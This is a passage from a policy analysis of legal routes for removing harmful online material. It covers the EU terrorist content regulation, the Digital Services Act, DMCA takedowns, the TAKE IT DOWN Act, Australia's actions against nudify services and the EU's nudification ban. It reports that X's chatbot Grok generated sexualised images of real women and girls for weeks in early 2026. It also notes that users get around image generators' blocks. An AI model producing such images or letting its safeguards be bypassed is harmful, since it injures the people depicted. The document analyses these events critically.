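EDRi (2024), an association of European digital rights groups, complained that the Commission had published its first report on the regulation more than eight months late. EDRi had opposed the law from the start, objecting mainly that bodies other than courts can issue orders and that the one-hour deadline pushes platforms towards automatic filters. The regulation bars authorities from requiring automated tools or general monitoring, but FRA's findings suggest that this protects less than it appears to, because a service may adopt such tools anyway to reduce its legal risk.

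The European Commission argued in 2024 that orders had led to swift removal and that the regulation had helped to limit the spread of terrorist content. It pointed to safeguards such as cross-border review and court appeals, but nobody had used either by the end of 2023. The absence of appeals is weak evidence that the orders were sound, because FRA offers other explanations for it. Services have little reason to challenge an order over a user's post. Users may not know that an order exists, may have to sue in a foreign country, and may no longer care about a post on a current event by the time a court rules.

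The claim about limiting the spread of terrorist content is also hard to verify, because the Commission counted orders and removals but did not estimate how many people saw the material before it was removed or how much of it reappeared elsewhere.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA covers everything illegal under EU or national law, from counterfeit goods to fake nudes in countries that ban them. It offers several ways to get material removed, none with a one-hour deadline.

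| Route | Who starts it | What the service must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under Regulation 2021/784 | A national authority | Remove the material or block it across the EU | One hour |
| Referral | A national authority or Europol | Nothing; it may apply its own terms | None set |
| Order under Article 9 of the DSA | A national court or administrative authority | Report whether and when it carried out the order | Depends on the order and the law behind it |
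| Notice under Article 16 | Anyone | Assess the notice and decide | "Timely", with no fixed number of hours |
| Trusted flagger's notice under Article 22 | An approved organisation | Assess the notice ahead of others | Without undue delay |

Article 9 of the DSA standardises removal orders, but the power to issue them has to come from another law, such as a national ban on unlicensed gambling. The authority must state its legal basis and reasons, identify the material, explain how to appeal, and limit the order to the territory where it is strictly necessary. The service then has to report back. Each country's digital services coordinator, the regulator responsible for the DSA there, receives copies of the orders and publishes annual figures.

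Article 9 orders are much easier to justify under some laws than others. An official can look up whether a casino has a licence, but has to use judgement to decide whether a video glorifies terrorism. An order against an AI model would be easy to justify if the law named the model and banned it outright, but difficult if the authority had to show that the model was dangerous.

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act is a form of notice and takedown. Every hosting service, including model hosts such as Hugging Face, must let people report illegal material electronically. The person reporting must explain why the material is illegal and where it is. A host is normally not liable for illegal uploads it doesn't know about. But if a notice makes the illegality obvious without detailed legal analysis, the host is considered to know about the material and risks liability if it ignores the notice.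 The host still decides whether to remove the material, and if it does, it must give the user its reasons.

Reporting illegal content is not always easy. The European Commission obtained commitments from Meta to give Facebook and Instagram users more accessible ways to report such content and contest moderation decisions, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

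Under Article 22, a coordinator can give trusted flagger status to an organisation that has relevant expertise and is independent of the platforms. Online platforms must then deal with its notices first. A group experienced in detecting synthetic child abuse images, for example, could get a faster response than an ordinary user, but it could not force a platform to agree with its notices.

The largest services have broader duties. The Commission can designate platforms and search engines that 10 per cent of the EU population visit each month, and it supervises them directly (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). National authorities enforce the rules against smaller services. A designated service must assess how it might contribute to systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission's case over X's chatbot Grok falls under this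 part of the law.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). The extra duties begin four months after designation, so OpenAI will soon have to assess the risk that ChatGPT spreads illegal content in the EU. This duty matters even when nobody posts an answer publicly, so it could lead OpenAI to prevent private answers that a one-hour order can't reach. But it works slowly, through risk assessments, audits and investigations, and would be of little use to an official who wanted a particular answer removed the same day.

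### The time before the hour starts

The one-hour deadline covers only the last stage of a removal. Before issuing an order, the authority has to find and assess the material. It should also check with other countries and, where appropriate, with Europol, to avoid disrupting an investigation by removing evidence that detectives are watching. Except in an emergency, it must give 12 hours' notice to a service it has never sent an order, so the deadline for a first order falls at least 13 hours after first contact.

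The German orders of 2023 give some idea of the real timescale. Hamas attacked on 7 October. Germany issued its first six orders against Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad propaganda on 16 October, followed by 16 on 18 October and five on 24 October. Some of the posts may have been only a few days old, but the material had been online for more than an hour when the orders arrived, because the police had first sent referrals and waited for a response.

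The official statistics can't fill this gap because the regulation requires governments to collect data on how quickly services remove content, but not on when each item first appeared. If a service deletes a month-old bomb recipe 50 minutes after receiving an order, the removal counts as a success. Removing propaganda that late would still have some value, but for working instructions, the month online matters far more than the 50 minutes.

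Faster detection would shorten the wait, and the regulation has a mechanism for this. An authority can declare a service "exposed" to terrorist content, for example after two final orders within 12 months. The service must then take protective measures of its own choosing, such as hiring more moderators or making it easier for users to report material. By the end of 2023, no authority had made such a declaration. FRA warns that the mere prospect of one can lead services to delete lawful posts in advance. AI-written instructions would make choosing measures harder, because new wording defeats hash matching, and software that analyses meaning is more likely to also flag chemistry lessons and news reports.

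## Copyright notice and takedown and the 48-hour rule for intimate images

Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, copyright owners can get material taken offline without involving any official. They write to the service that carries the material, and the service usually removes it. This process is called notice and takedown. In 2025 Congress created a similar notice and takedown system for intimate images, with a 48-hour deadline.

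### How a section 512 notice works

Copyright owners can sue a company for storing or linking to infringing files that its users posted. Section 512 provides a safe harbour, which protects the company from paying damages if it meets certain conditions. The main condition is that it responds to notices, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains how it must do so.

The copyright owner or an agent sends a notice that identifies the copyrighted work and the location of the infringing copy. The service must then "act expeditiously" to remove the copy or block access to it, and promptly tell the user who uploaded it. The law sets no fixed deadline, though large services are generally expected to act faster than small ones. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. The service must then restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, so even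 a user who objects immediately loses it for about two weeks. The service doesn't have to restore the material if the owner reports having sued the user.

The requirements are also stricter for the user than for the sender. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only to being authorised to act for the copyright owner. The sender need only state a good-faith belief that the material infringes, although one who knowingly lies may have to pay damages. The user must swear to a belief that the removal was mistaken, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and provide a name, address and telephone number, so someone who posts anonymously may well prefer to lose a lawful file.

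The Copyright Office calls compliance with a notice "always voluntary", but a service that refuses loses its safe harbour for that material. Section 230 does not shield it from copyright claims, and a court can award up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. If the service obeys a bad notice, it loses one file and annoys one user, who cannot sue over the removal as long as the service follows the counter-notice procedure. A service that cannot tell who is right will therefore usually remove the file.

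Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, and heard much the same. Services commonly favoured removal because they did not want to risk the company in a dispute over a minor part of its business. They described counter-notices as impractical and rare.

### 108 million requests in six months

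Urban and colleagues also checked how accurate the requests were. They obtained all the notices that Lumen, a public archive, had received from May to October 2013. These contained 108,331,663 requests, each typically naming one web address. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826, comparing the work the sender claimed to own with the material at the address.

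In 4.2 per cent of the sampled takedown requests, the targeted material plainly did not match the copyrighted work. One request on behalf of Paramount concerned the film *An Officer and a Gentleman* but targeted *Anchorman*. Another, meant to protect a song by Usher, targeted the film *House of Usher*. The same rate across the whole archive would mean about 4.5 million such mistakes in six months.

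The study also found that 28.4 per cent of requests were of questionable validity. About 15 per cent of the sample did not clearly identify the work or the material, and 7 per cent targeted material that might have been fair use, the American exception for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. Nearly all the requests came from automated systems, some of which their operators had neglected. One enforcement company, MarkMonitor, sent more than 57,000 requests about four file-sharing sites that had shut down in 2012.

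People made mistakes too. Urban and colleagues examined a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, where senders were mostly individuals and small businesses, and had doubts about 70.2 per cent of them. One person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, all of them probably invalid. Without that sender the figure was 36.8 per cent, still higher than for the automated requests.

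The 4.2 per cent figure is the stronger of the two main results, because removing the wrong film is clearly an error. "Questionable" is a looser category, and the copyright owner might have won many of those disputes. Google helped to fund the research and has an interest in showing that notices are unreliable, although the researchers report that it had no say over methods or results. However, the study probably missed some errors. The reviewers could not see the material in 26 per cent of cases, often because it was already gone, and assumed that those requests were valid unless something suggested otherwise.

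The sample is also narrow, since 99.8 per cent of the requests went to Google's web search, and removing a search result leaves the file itself in place. The data did not include YouTube, which might have had quite different problems.

Urban and colleagues cite an overall takedown rate of 97.5 per cent that Google reported for an earlier period. If Google was still accepting requests at a similar rate in 2013, most of the questionable ones must have succeeded. The reviewers found no counter-notices in either sample.

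Despite these errors, copyright takedown operates at a volume that no regulator has approached. The archive took in about 24,500 requests an hour. At that rate, it would have taken about eight minutes to match the roughly 3,400 orders that European authorities issued under the terrorist content regulation in more than three years. The volume then grew, and by late 2015 Google was receiving around 17 million requests a week. Its running total for web search passed ten billion in late 2024. These totals don't measure accuracy, which someone can check only by opening the links.

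Similar automation could deal with the large number of harmful AI files. A program could send notices about all of the roughly 34,000 "Celebrity" models on Civitai in an afternoon. If 4.2 per cent of those notices named the wrong file, about 1,400 people would have a model removed by mistake.

### Keeping copies from coming back

Like an official order, a section 512 notice covers only the copies it identifies, so the copyright owner has to send another whenever somebody uploads the same film again. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that the law does not require a service to actively monitor its users. The service must, however, have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, which at least slows down a user who keeps uploading.

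Copyright owners have long wanted "staydown", meaning that a service that has removed a work should keep it off. Some large services do this voluntarily. They use hash matching to block exact copies, or fingerprinting, which compares features of the sound or picture and can recognise cropped or re-recorded copies. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive goes further than American law by requiring large sharing platforms to make best efforts to prevent future uploads of works that owners have identified to them.

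Staydown saves owners from sending the same notice repeatedly, but a wrong entry in a filter blocks every later upload, including a parody or a review that quotes the work lawfully, while a wrong notice removes only one file. Cost is another problem. Most of the services that Urban and colleagues studied received few notices and had people read them. Some feared that they would be expected to filter as the largest companies do, which they could not afford.

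Fingerprinting would work less well for AI models than for films. A copied film has to look like the original to be useful to a viewer, but two models can behave almost identically even when their weights differ throughout.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Copyright is a poor tool for victims of intimate-image abuse because it usually belongs to whoever took the picture. A woman can send a section 512 notice about a selfie, but not about a photograph her former partner took.

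In the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the US Congress instead gave the person in the picture the right to request its removal. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The crime includes publishing a "digital forgery", an intimate image made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. The act also requires platforms to remove such images on request, and gave them until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for handling requests.

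| | Section 512 of the DMCA | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send a notice | The copyright owner or an agent | The person depicted or someone authorised to act for them |
| What the sender swears to | Authority to act for the owner, under penalty of perjury | Nothing under oath; a signed statement of good-faith belief |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | As soon as possible, and at most 48 hours after a valid request |
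| Other copies | No duty beyond the copies identified | Reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies |
| Uploader's remedy | Counter-notice, then restoration after 10 to 14 business days | None in the act |
| If the service does nothing | It loses its safe harbour | The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties |

The platform duties apply to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from users, such as social media, messaging and video-sharing services, and to any site that publishes nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of its business. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duties, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). Ignoring a request therefore breaks a federal rule, while a service that ignores a copyright notice only risks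 a lawsuit.

The duty concerning copies is a weak form of staydown. It covers only copies that are "known" and "identical", so a platform could satisfy it with hash matching. A cropped version would need a new request, as would a second fake that the same person generated from the same photograph. The act does not expressly require platforms to block later uploads, though the FTC's guidance encourages them to use tools that prevent re-uploading, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026).

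Gizmodo's *FTC’s Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* reported when enforcement began that free-speech critics predict a disaster. The lack of a counter-notice is the best evidence for their view. A platform faces a penalty for wrongly keeping an image, but it is immune from claims over removing a lawful image if it acted in good faith because the circumstances made the image look unlawful. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to consider this protection when deciding how to handle close cases.

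The removal duty is also broader than the crime. The crime does not cover images of adults that are a matter of public concern, or that show what the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, but the removal provisions lack these exceptions. A politician could therefore ask a platform to remove a newsworthy picture, or an adult performer could ask it to remove a scene sold commercially, and the platform would have two days to decide whether publication was consensual. The removal provisions set no penalty for false requests.

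But copying the DMCA's counter-notice would be a bad solution. An abuser could send one and have the image back online within three weeks unless the victim filed a lawsuit, which many victims could not afford. Congress could instead have let the uploader request a prompt review while the image stayed hidden, which would have corrected some mistaken removals without exposing victims again.

### Enforcement since May 2026

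Before the compliance deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to warn more than a dozen companies, including Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Puts Tech Companies on Alert for Nonconsensual Images Law* (2026) reported. On 19 May the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline or have no removal process.

A day later, the FTC sent letters to 12 nudify services, which it did not name publicly, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its template for the letters (2026), the FTC alleges that each site lacks a process for requesting the removal of images on it. The site has 48 hours to contact the agency with a plan to comply, but the letter is not a formal finding that the site broke the law.

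Prosecutors have acted more forcefully. By mid-June the Justice Department had announced a first conviction and another criminal case under the act, WilmerHale reports. Together with the Department of Homeland Security, it had also obtained a warrant to seize two domains used to publish fake intimate images. Seizing a domain disables a whole site at its usual address, even if the owner ignores removal requests.

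None of these steps penalised a platform for missing the 48-hour deadline. In September the FTC was still asking the public for cases in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Without figures on how many requests platforms receive, how quickly they respond and how many they get wrong, nobody can yet say whether the deadline works. The act would be much easier to evaluate if platforms had to send the requests they receive to an archive such as Lumen, with the images and victims' names removed.

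The act applies to published images, not the tools that make them. A victim can request the removal of an image "published on the covered platform". A nudify service that returns a picture to one customer arguably hasn't published it, and the victim probably doesn't know it exists. The letters to the 12 sites were about the missing removal process, not the undressing itself, so a site could resolve that complaint by adding a form and continue to generate the images.

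Minnesota tried to ban the technology itself, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns both Grok and nudify apps but considers the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

### Can a model be an infringing copy?

A developer could try to use copyright to get a model taken down by claiming that the weights are its own work and that someone else is sharing them without permission, as Meta did after its LLaMA weights leaked. The owner of a song or photograph could instead claim that the weights contain a copy of it.

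The developer's copyright claim is uncertain because American copyright protects only human authorship and a computer calculates the weights. The claim fails if the developer released the model under an ordinary open-source licence. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* that a developer cannot withdraw such a licence or stop people from sharing the files further. Their example is Microsoft's WizardLM 2, which the company published on Hugging Face and soon deleted because it had not gone through toxicity testing. Users had already downloaded and reshared the model, as the licence allowed.

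Gagnon and colleagues propose a new kind of licence that the developer could revoke in good faith to prevent harm. Revocation would have to apply to everybody, and users would get a period, 30 days in their example, to stop using the model. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the revocation too. Revocation would give developers grounds to send takedown notices to model hosts that carry copies, if copyright protects the weights.

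Two European courts considered the other claim, that weights contain copies of training material, within a week of each other in November 2025.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich after ChatGPT produced recognisable versions of the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The regional court concluded that the underlying models had memorised the lyrics and were therefore themselves reproductions of them. It reached this conclusion even though the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across many numbers, because a work can be fixed in a form that people need technical help to perceive. The judgment was not final when the court issued it, since OpenAI could appeal.

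Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model for download there. Getty did not contend that the model's weights stored its pictures. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed Getty's copyright. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but rejected Getty's argument, holding that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

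The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the facts differed. The Munich court saw outputs that matched the lyrics, while both sides in the London case accepted that the model stored none of the pictures. An English judge shown proof of memorisation might well find an infringing copy. Whether a model counts as a copy could then vary between models, and even between songs in the same model.

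That makes a notice against a model hard to assess. A host can compare a film with the film named in a notice, but to check for memorised lyrics it would have to run the model, try various prompts and decide how closely the output matches the lyrics. Many hosts would probably remove the file, for the same reasons they remove other doubtful material. If a host refused, the sender would need a court that accepted the Munich reasoning.

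Even then, a copyright claim would depend on whether a model had memorised protected work, which does not make it dangerous. A songwriter could demand the removal of a harmless model that reproduces a chorus. If a biologist found a model that gives competent help with a biological weapon, the biologist would have no copyright to enforce, and copyright holders might be unable to prove that the model had memorised their work.

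## Enforcement against nudify services and Grok

Even if a platform deletes a fake nude within hours, the service that made it can produce another in seconds. In September 2025 Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, said her office succeeded in removing intimate images up to 98 per cent of the time. But in the previous 18 months, eSafety had received more than twice as many reports of digitally altered images from people under 18 as in the seven years before that. Regulators in Australia and Europe have therefore begun to act against the tools that generate the images.

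### Australia's codes and standards

Besides removal notices, Australia has industry codes and standards, which govern how a service operates. Industry associations draft the codes, and eSafety registers a code if it considers the safeguards adequate. If not, eSafety can write a binding standard instead. Each code or standard covers one of eight sections of the online industry, such as social media, messaging, search engines or app stores. Nudify websites belong to a broad section called designated internet services, which covers most websites outside the other sections.

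A standard in force since December 2024 requires AI services to guard against the creation of child sexual exploitation material and also has provisions on model hosts. A code in force since March 2026 requires services that can generate pornography to check that their users are adults.

eSafety enforces these rules in steps. It can begin with a formal warning. Under a code, it can then issue a direction to comply, and if the provider ignores the direction, eSafety can ask the Federal Court to impose a penalty. It can also order search engines to delist the site.

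| | Removal notice under section 109 | Direction to comply with a code |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Particular material | The way a service operates |
| What eSafety must be satisfied of | The material is class 1 | The provider has breached the code |
| Time to comply | 24 hours, unless eSafety allows longer | 14 and 30 days in two cases in 2026 |
| Maximum penalty for a company | A$825,000 | A$49.5 million |
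| Effect on new images | None | Can stop the service from making them for Australians |

The maximum penalty for ignoring a direction is 60 times as large, but eSafety would have to collect it. The nudify providers it has pursued were based in the United Kingdom and Argentina, and eSafety has not yet had to prove in court that it could enforce a penalty abroad against any of them.

### From warning to withdrawal

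eSafety sent its first formal warning in September 2025, to a UK-based company that ran two of the world's most visited nudify websites. The two sites attracted about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and students had used them to make explicit images of their classmates. The sites advertised the undressing of "any girl" and offered options labelled "schoolgirl" and "sex mode", which made it hard for the company to present the abuse as an unforeseen misuse of a general tool.

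The company had withdrawn from Australia by 27 November, eight to twelve weeks after the warning. eSafety later said the withdrawal covered three services, one more than it had mentioned in September. The services then returned under a new owner, with mandatory age checks.

The next case began soon after the new code took effect in March 2026, when eSafety contacted an Argentina-based provider whose service received nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. The provider did not reply. On 19 May eSafety issued a direction to comply, and the company had 14 days to put protections in place (eSafety, 2026). By 26 June the service and two associated ones had blocked Australian users. According to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*, the landing pages would stay up with blurred content and no way to log in. The services said they would stay offline until they had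 age checks.

That took at most 38 days from the direction, and possibly no more than the 14 eSafety had set. It was a good result against a company that had ignored earlier emails, but far slower than a removal notice is supposed to be. However, a shutdown also prevents new images.

eSafety directed another provider to comply by 16 July, and the company promised to do so. The regulator concluded in June that Australia's seven most widely used nudify services had all either withdrawn or taken steps to comply.

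### What the directions told providers to do

The published directions are much narrower than the public statements about them. Inman Grant said that nudify services had "absolutely no positive use case", but eSafety's direction of 19 May, the *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code*, lists only two breaches, both failures to check age. The first was letting people use the service or generate pornography without age checks, and the second was letting them view pornography without age checks. The direction of 16 June lists the same two breaches. eSafety blacked out the provider's name in each published direction.

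Neither direction required the provider to stop making nude images of people without their consent. A service could comply with both by verifying that each customer was over 18, and adults could still upload photographs of colleagues. The three services that returned under a new owner seem to have done roughly this. Age checks should still reduce the abuse in schools that prompted the first warning, but they do little to protect adult victims.

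eSafety had few options under the code because it deals with children's access to adult material. The Australian government announced in September 2025 that it would legislate against nudify services themselves, but eSafety was still waiting for those powers in June 2026. The warning to the UK company had a stronger basis because the standard covers the creation of illegal images of children, regardless of the creator's age.

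A provider that objects to a direction can ask eSafety to reconsider within 30 days, or apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal within 28 days. These safeguards matter less here than they did for the Zarutska video, because a mistaken direction would temporarily cut off Australians' access to a pornography generator rather than to footage of a news event.

### Where the users went

eSafety's announcements give no figures for VPN use after the withdrawals, or for total Australian traffic to nudify sites. They do contain one hint that users moved. The Argentina-based service had a sharp rise in Australian traffic over roughly the six months before the May direction, a period that began around the time the UK company's services withdrew. Some of the new visitors had probably come from those services, but the whole market was growing, so the timing does not prove it.

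Users can easily find a replacement nudify service. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation, examined ten nudify websites and reported that a simple Google search led to pages that compare and promote such sites. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes accounts on X that rank the tools and run competitions for free credits. AlgorithmWatch, Marsh's organisation, reported one post to X that invited readers to see a neighbour without clothes, and X replied that the post did not violate its policies.

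Global traffic has risen despite the Australian withdrawals. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. A year later, Indicator counted over 38 million visits to the ten most visited sites. The two lists may contain different sites, so the true growth could be smaller than these figures suggest. Australia is a small part of the market, and a service can leave it without losing much.

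*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that closing one site at a time achieves little because the technologies that support it remain, so the site can quickly reappear. The paper identifies 11 kinds of technology that sustain the abuse, from training datasets and models to search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. Indicator found that five of the leading sites used the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and six let customers sign in with a Google account. Meta ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools in the weeks after 10 September 2025.

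An authority may therefore achieve more by pressuring those suppliers, most of which are large companies with known addresses and reputations to protect. eSafety has started examining whether app stores and search engines meet their obligations under the codes.

### Grok, December 2025 to October 2026

Grok works inside X, so unlike a nudify site, it could post images directly to a large social network, often beneath the victim's own photograph. X controlled both the generator and the platform carrying the images, so one company could have stopped the abuse at its source.

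| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Grok gains an image-editing feature on X, and users begin making sexualised pictures of real women and girls |
| Early January 2026 | X warns users against making illegal content; eSafety writes to X about Grok's safeguards |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, temporarily block Grok |
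| About 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | X announces that it will stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 14 October | Ofcom publishes an update on its investigation |

Ding and colleagues put the output in the thousands. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that there were about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, roughly 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Its definition of sexualised included people in swimwear, so the estimate is not a count of illegal images.

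eSafety, meanwhile, had seen reports about Grok rise from almost none to "several" over a couple of weeks. Complaints to a regulator were evidently a very poor measure of what was happening. eSafety said that it would use removal notices where images met the legal threshold, but it would have had to find and list each post while Grok was producing thousands more.

X first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's warning that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Punishing users afterwards left the feature running. X introduced its first restriction about two weeks after the abuse began, and a broader one after about three. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), dated 22 January and relaying reporting by Politico, noted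 that the changes did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant. An effective restriction therefore took at least three weeks from the first reports, and more than four if it had to cover the assistant too.

Technical difficulty can't explain the delay, since X managed to put image generation behind a paywall without removing Grok. None of the three regulators ordered X to switch the feature off during those weeks. University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* reports law professor Guido Noto La Diega's view that EU law allows authorities to order a platform to change such a feature or turn it off. The Commission opened its investigation 12 days after X announced the broader restriction.

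The national blocks worked faster than the investigations, but they also cut off Grok's lawful uses, and anyone with a VPN could get around them. Indonesia and Malaysia had both restored access by early February. The blocks' effect on X is hard to separate from that of the publicity, the threat of fines and other governments' complaints, which all came in the same two weeks.

The formal cases have taken much longer. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In March, Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* argued that the Digital Services Act would not fulfil its potential unless the Commission's investigation produced results. Cases this slow are a poor way to stop a feature that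 is already in use, though they may change how X designs later ones.

### One category for each service

In August 2026 X won a case that limits which Australian rules apply to a service with several functions. The Federal Court of Australia's *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026) records that both sides accepted that X was a "social media service", so the code for social media applied to it. eSafety argued that X was also a "relevant electronic service", the category for email, messaging, chat and online games, because its users can message each other. eSafety wanted X to comply with the stricter standard it had written for that category.

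An early draft of the standard would have assigned each service to the rules that best matched its main function. eSafety removed this test before registering the standard in June 2024. According to an internal email, eSafety made the change to stop "forum shopping", in which a company chooses the weaker set of rules.

Justice Raper held that X could belong to only one category. She acknowledged that the act does not expressly make the categories exclusive, but it defines a social media service by its "sole or primary purpose". Nearly every social network includes messaging, so if messaging were enough to put a network in the second category, the first would have little use. The act also has a rule for conflicts between a standard and a code, but none for conflicts between two codes or two standards. She took this as a sign that Parliament expected each service to have one set of rules.

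eSafety objected that companies would be able to select their own rules. The judge replied that a service's category is an objective question, which a company cannot settle by choosing a label. She was also concerned that eSafety's reading would let it bypass a code that an industry had negotiated, by applying a standard written for a different industry.

The judgment did not deal with Grok, but its reasoning matters for any service that combines a network, private messaging and an image generator. In its May and June directions, eSafety classified the nudify sites as "high impact generative AI" within the category of designated internet services. The act excludes social media services from designated internet services. If Grok's image tool is a feature of X, the rules that eSafety used against the nudify sites probably do not apply to it, even if it produces the same pictures. eSafety could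 argue that Grok is a separate service, and the argument would be stronger for people who use Grok through its own website or app than for those who tag it in a reply on X.

X still has to follow the social media code, and section 109 removal notices cover services in all three categories. Justice Raper also pointed out that eSafety could write a standard for social media. To replace an existing code with a standard, eSafety must find the code deficient, ask the industry in writing to fix it and wait for a set period. This procedure may be fair to companies, but it could not have helped during the first weeks of the Grok episode. The problem may be temporary, since the digital duty of care that Parliament passed in November will replace the codes.

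### The European ban

The Digital Services Act could cover Grok because Grok was part of a large platform. As Tech Policy Press explains, the Act does not cover a nudify app that is neither a platform nor a search engine. Other laws had only partly filled this gap. In October 2025, for example, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred the nudify service Clothoff from processing Italians' personal data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025).

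In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to ban such tools directly, effective 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text. The amendment prohibits anyone from marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that creates or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexual activity, without that person's freely given "specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A second provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

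Without its test of safeguards, the law could outlaw almost any capable image generator, because a determined user can usually get one to produce a fake nude. The ban covers both systems built for that purpose and systems that a company puts on the market without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

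The hardest question in the law is how good the safeguards must be. OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, points out that users can get around the blocks. If an occasional failure breached the ban, every general image generator would be at risk of breaching it, but a very lenient test would let a nudify site keep operating with a weak filter. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for public comment until 8 January 2027, so the ban came into force before companies or national authorities had a final version.

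Köver reports that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, legally creates a new system and is liable for it. The original developer is therefore not liable for every misuse, but an authority has to find the person who made the change, who may be anonymous and outside Europe.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their global traffic. Their main safeguard appeared to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent, which does not show that the person in the photo agreed.

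The testers also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites, to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman did not exist. A regulator would face the same difficulty gathering evidence. Mantzarlis suggests giving testers legal protection to use real photographs that people have donated, or giving regulators full access to how the sites process images.

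Only one of the ten sites appeared to have gone offline, and it was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to a speed limit without cameras. The sites were tested on the ban's first day, which is early to judge its enforcement, although the companies had known the date since July.

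National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. Germany's network regulator has more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, while Ireland's AI office is only five months old. The Irish office will matter because Meta and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland. The ban gives these authorities a clear legal basis for acting against a nudify service, but it does not set a deadline in hours for taking the service offline. A large fine also does little to deter an operator whom no authority can identify.

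Meanwhile, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to intermediaries. Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta must explain what they do to stop the spread of nudify apps, but the requests don't oblige them to remove anything. The Commission calls app stores "often the main way" people get the apps, but Offlimits found no apps in either store aimed specifically at making nudes. Indicator did report that nudify tools often had apps there, and some may describe themselves as something else. Search engines look like a more promising target, because people need them to find replacements for sites that close.

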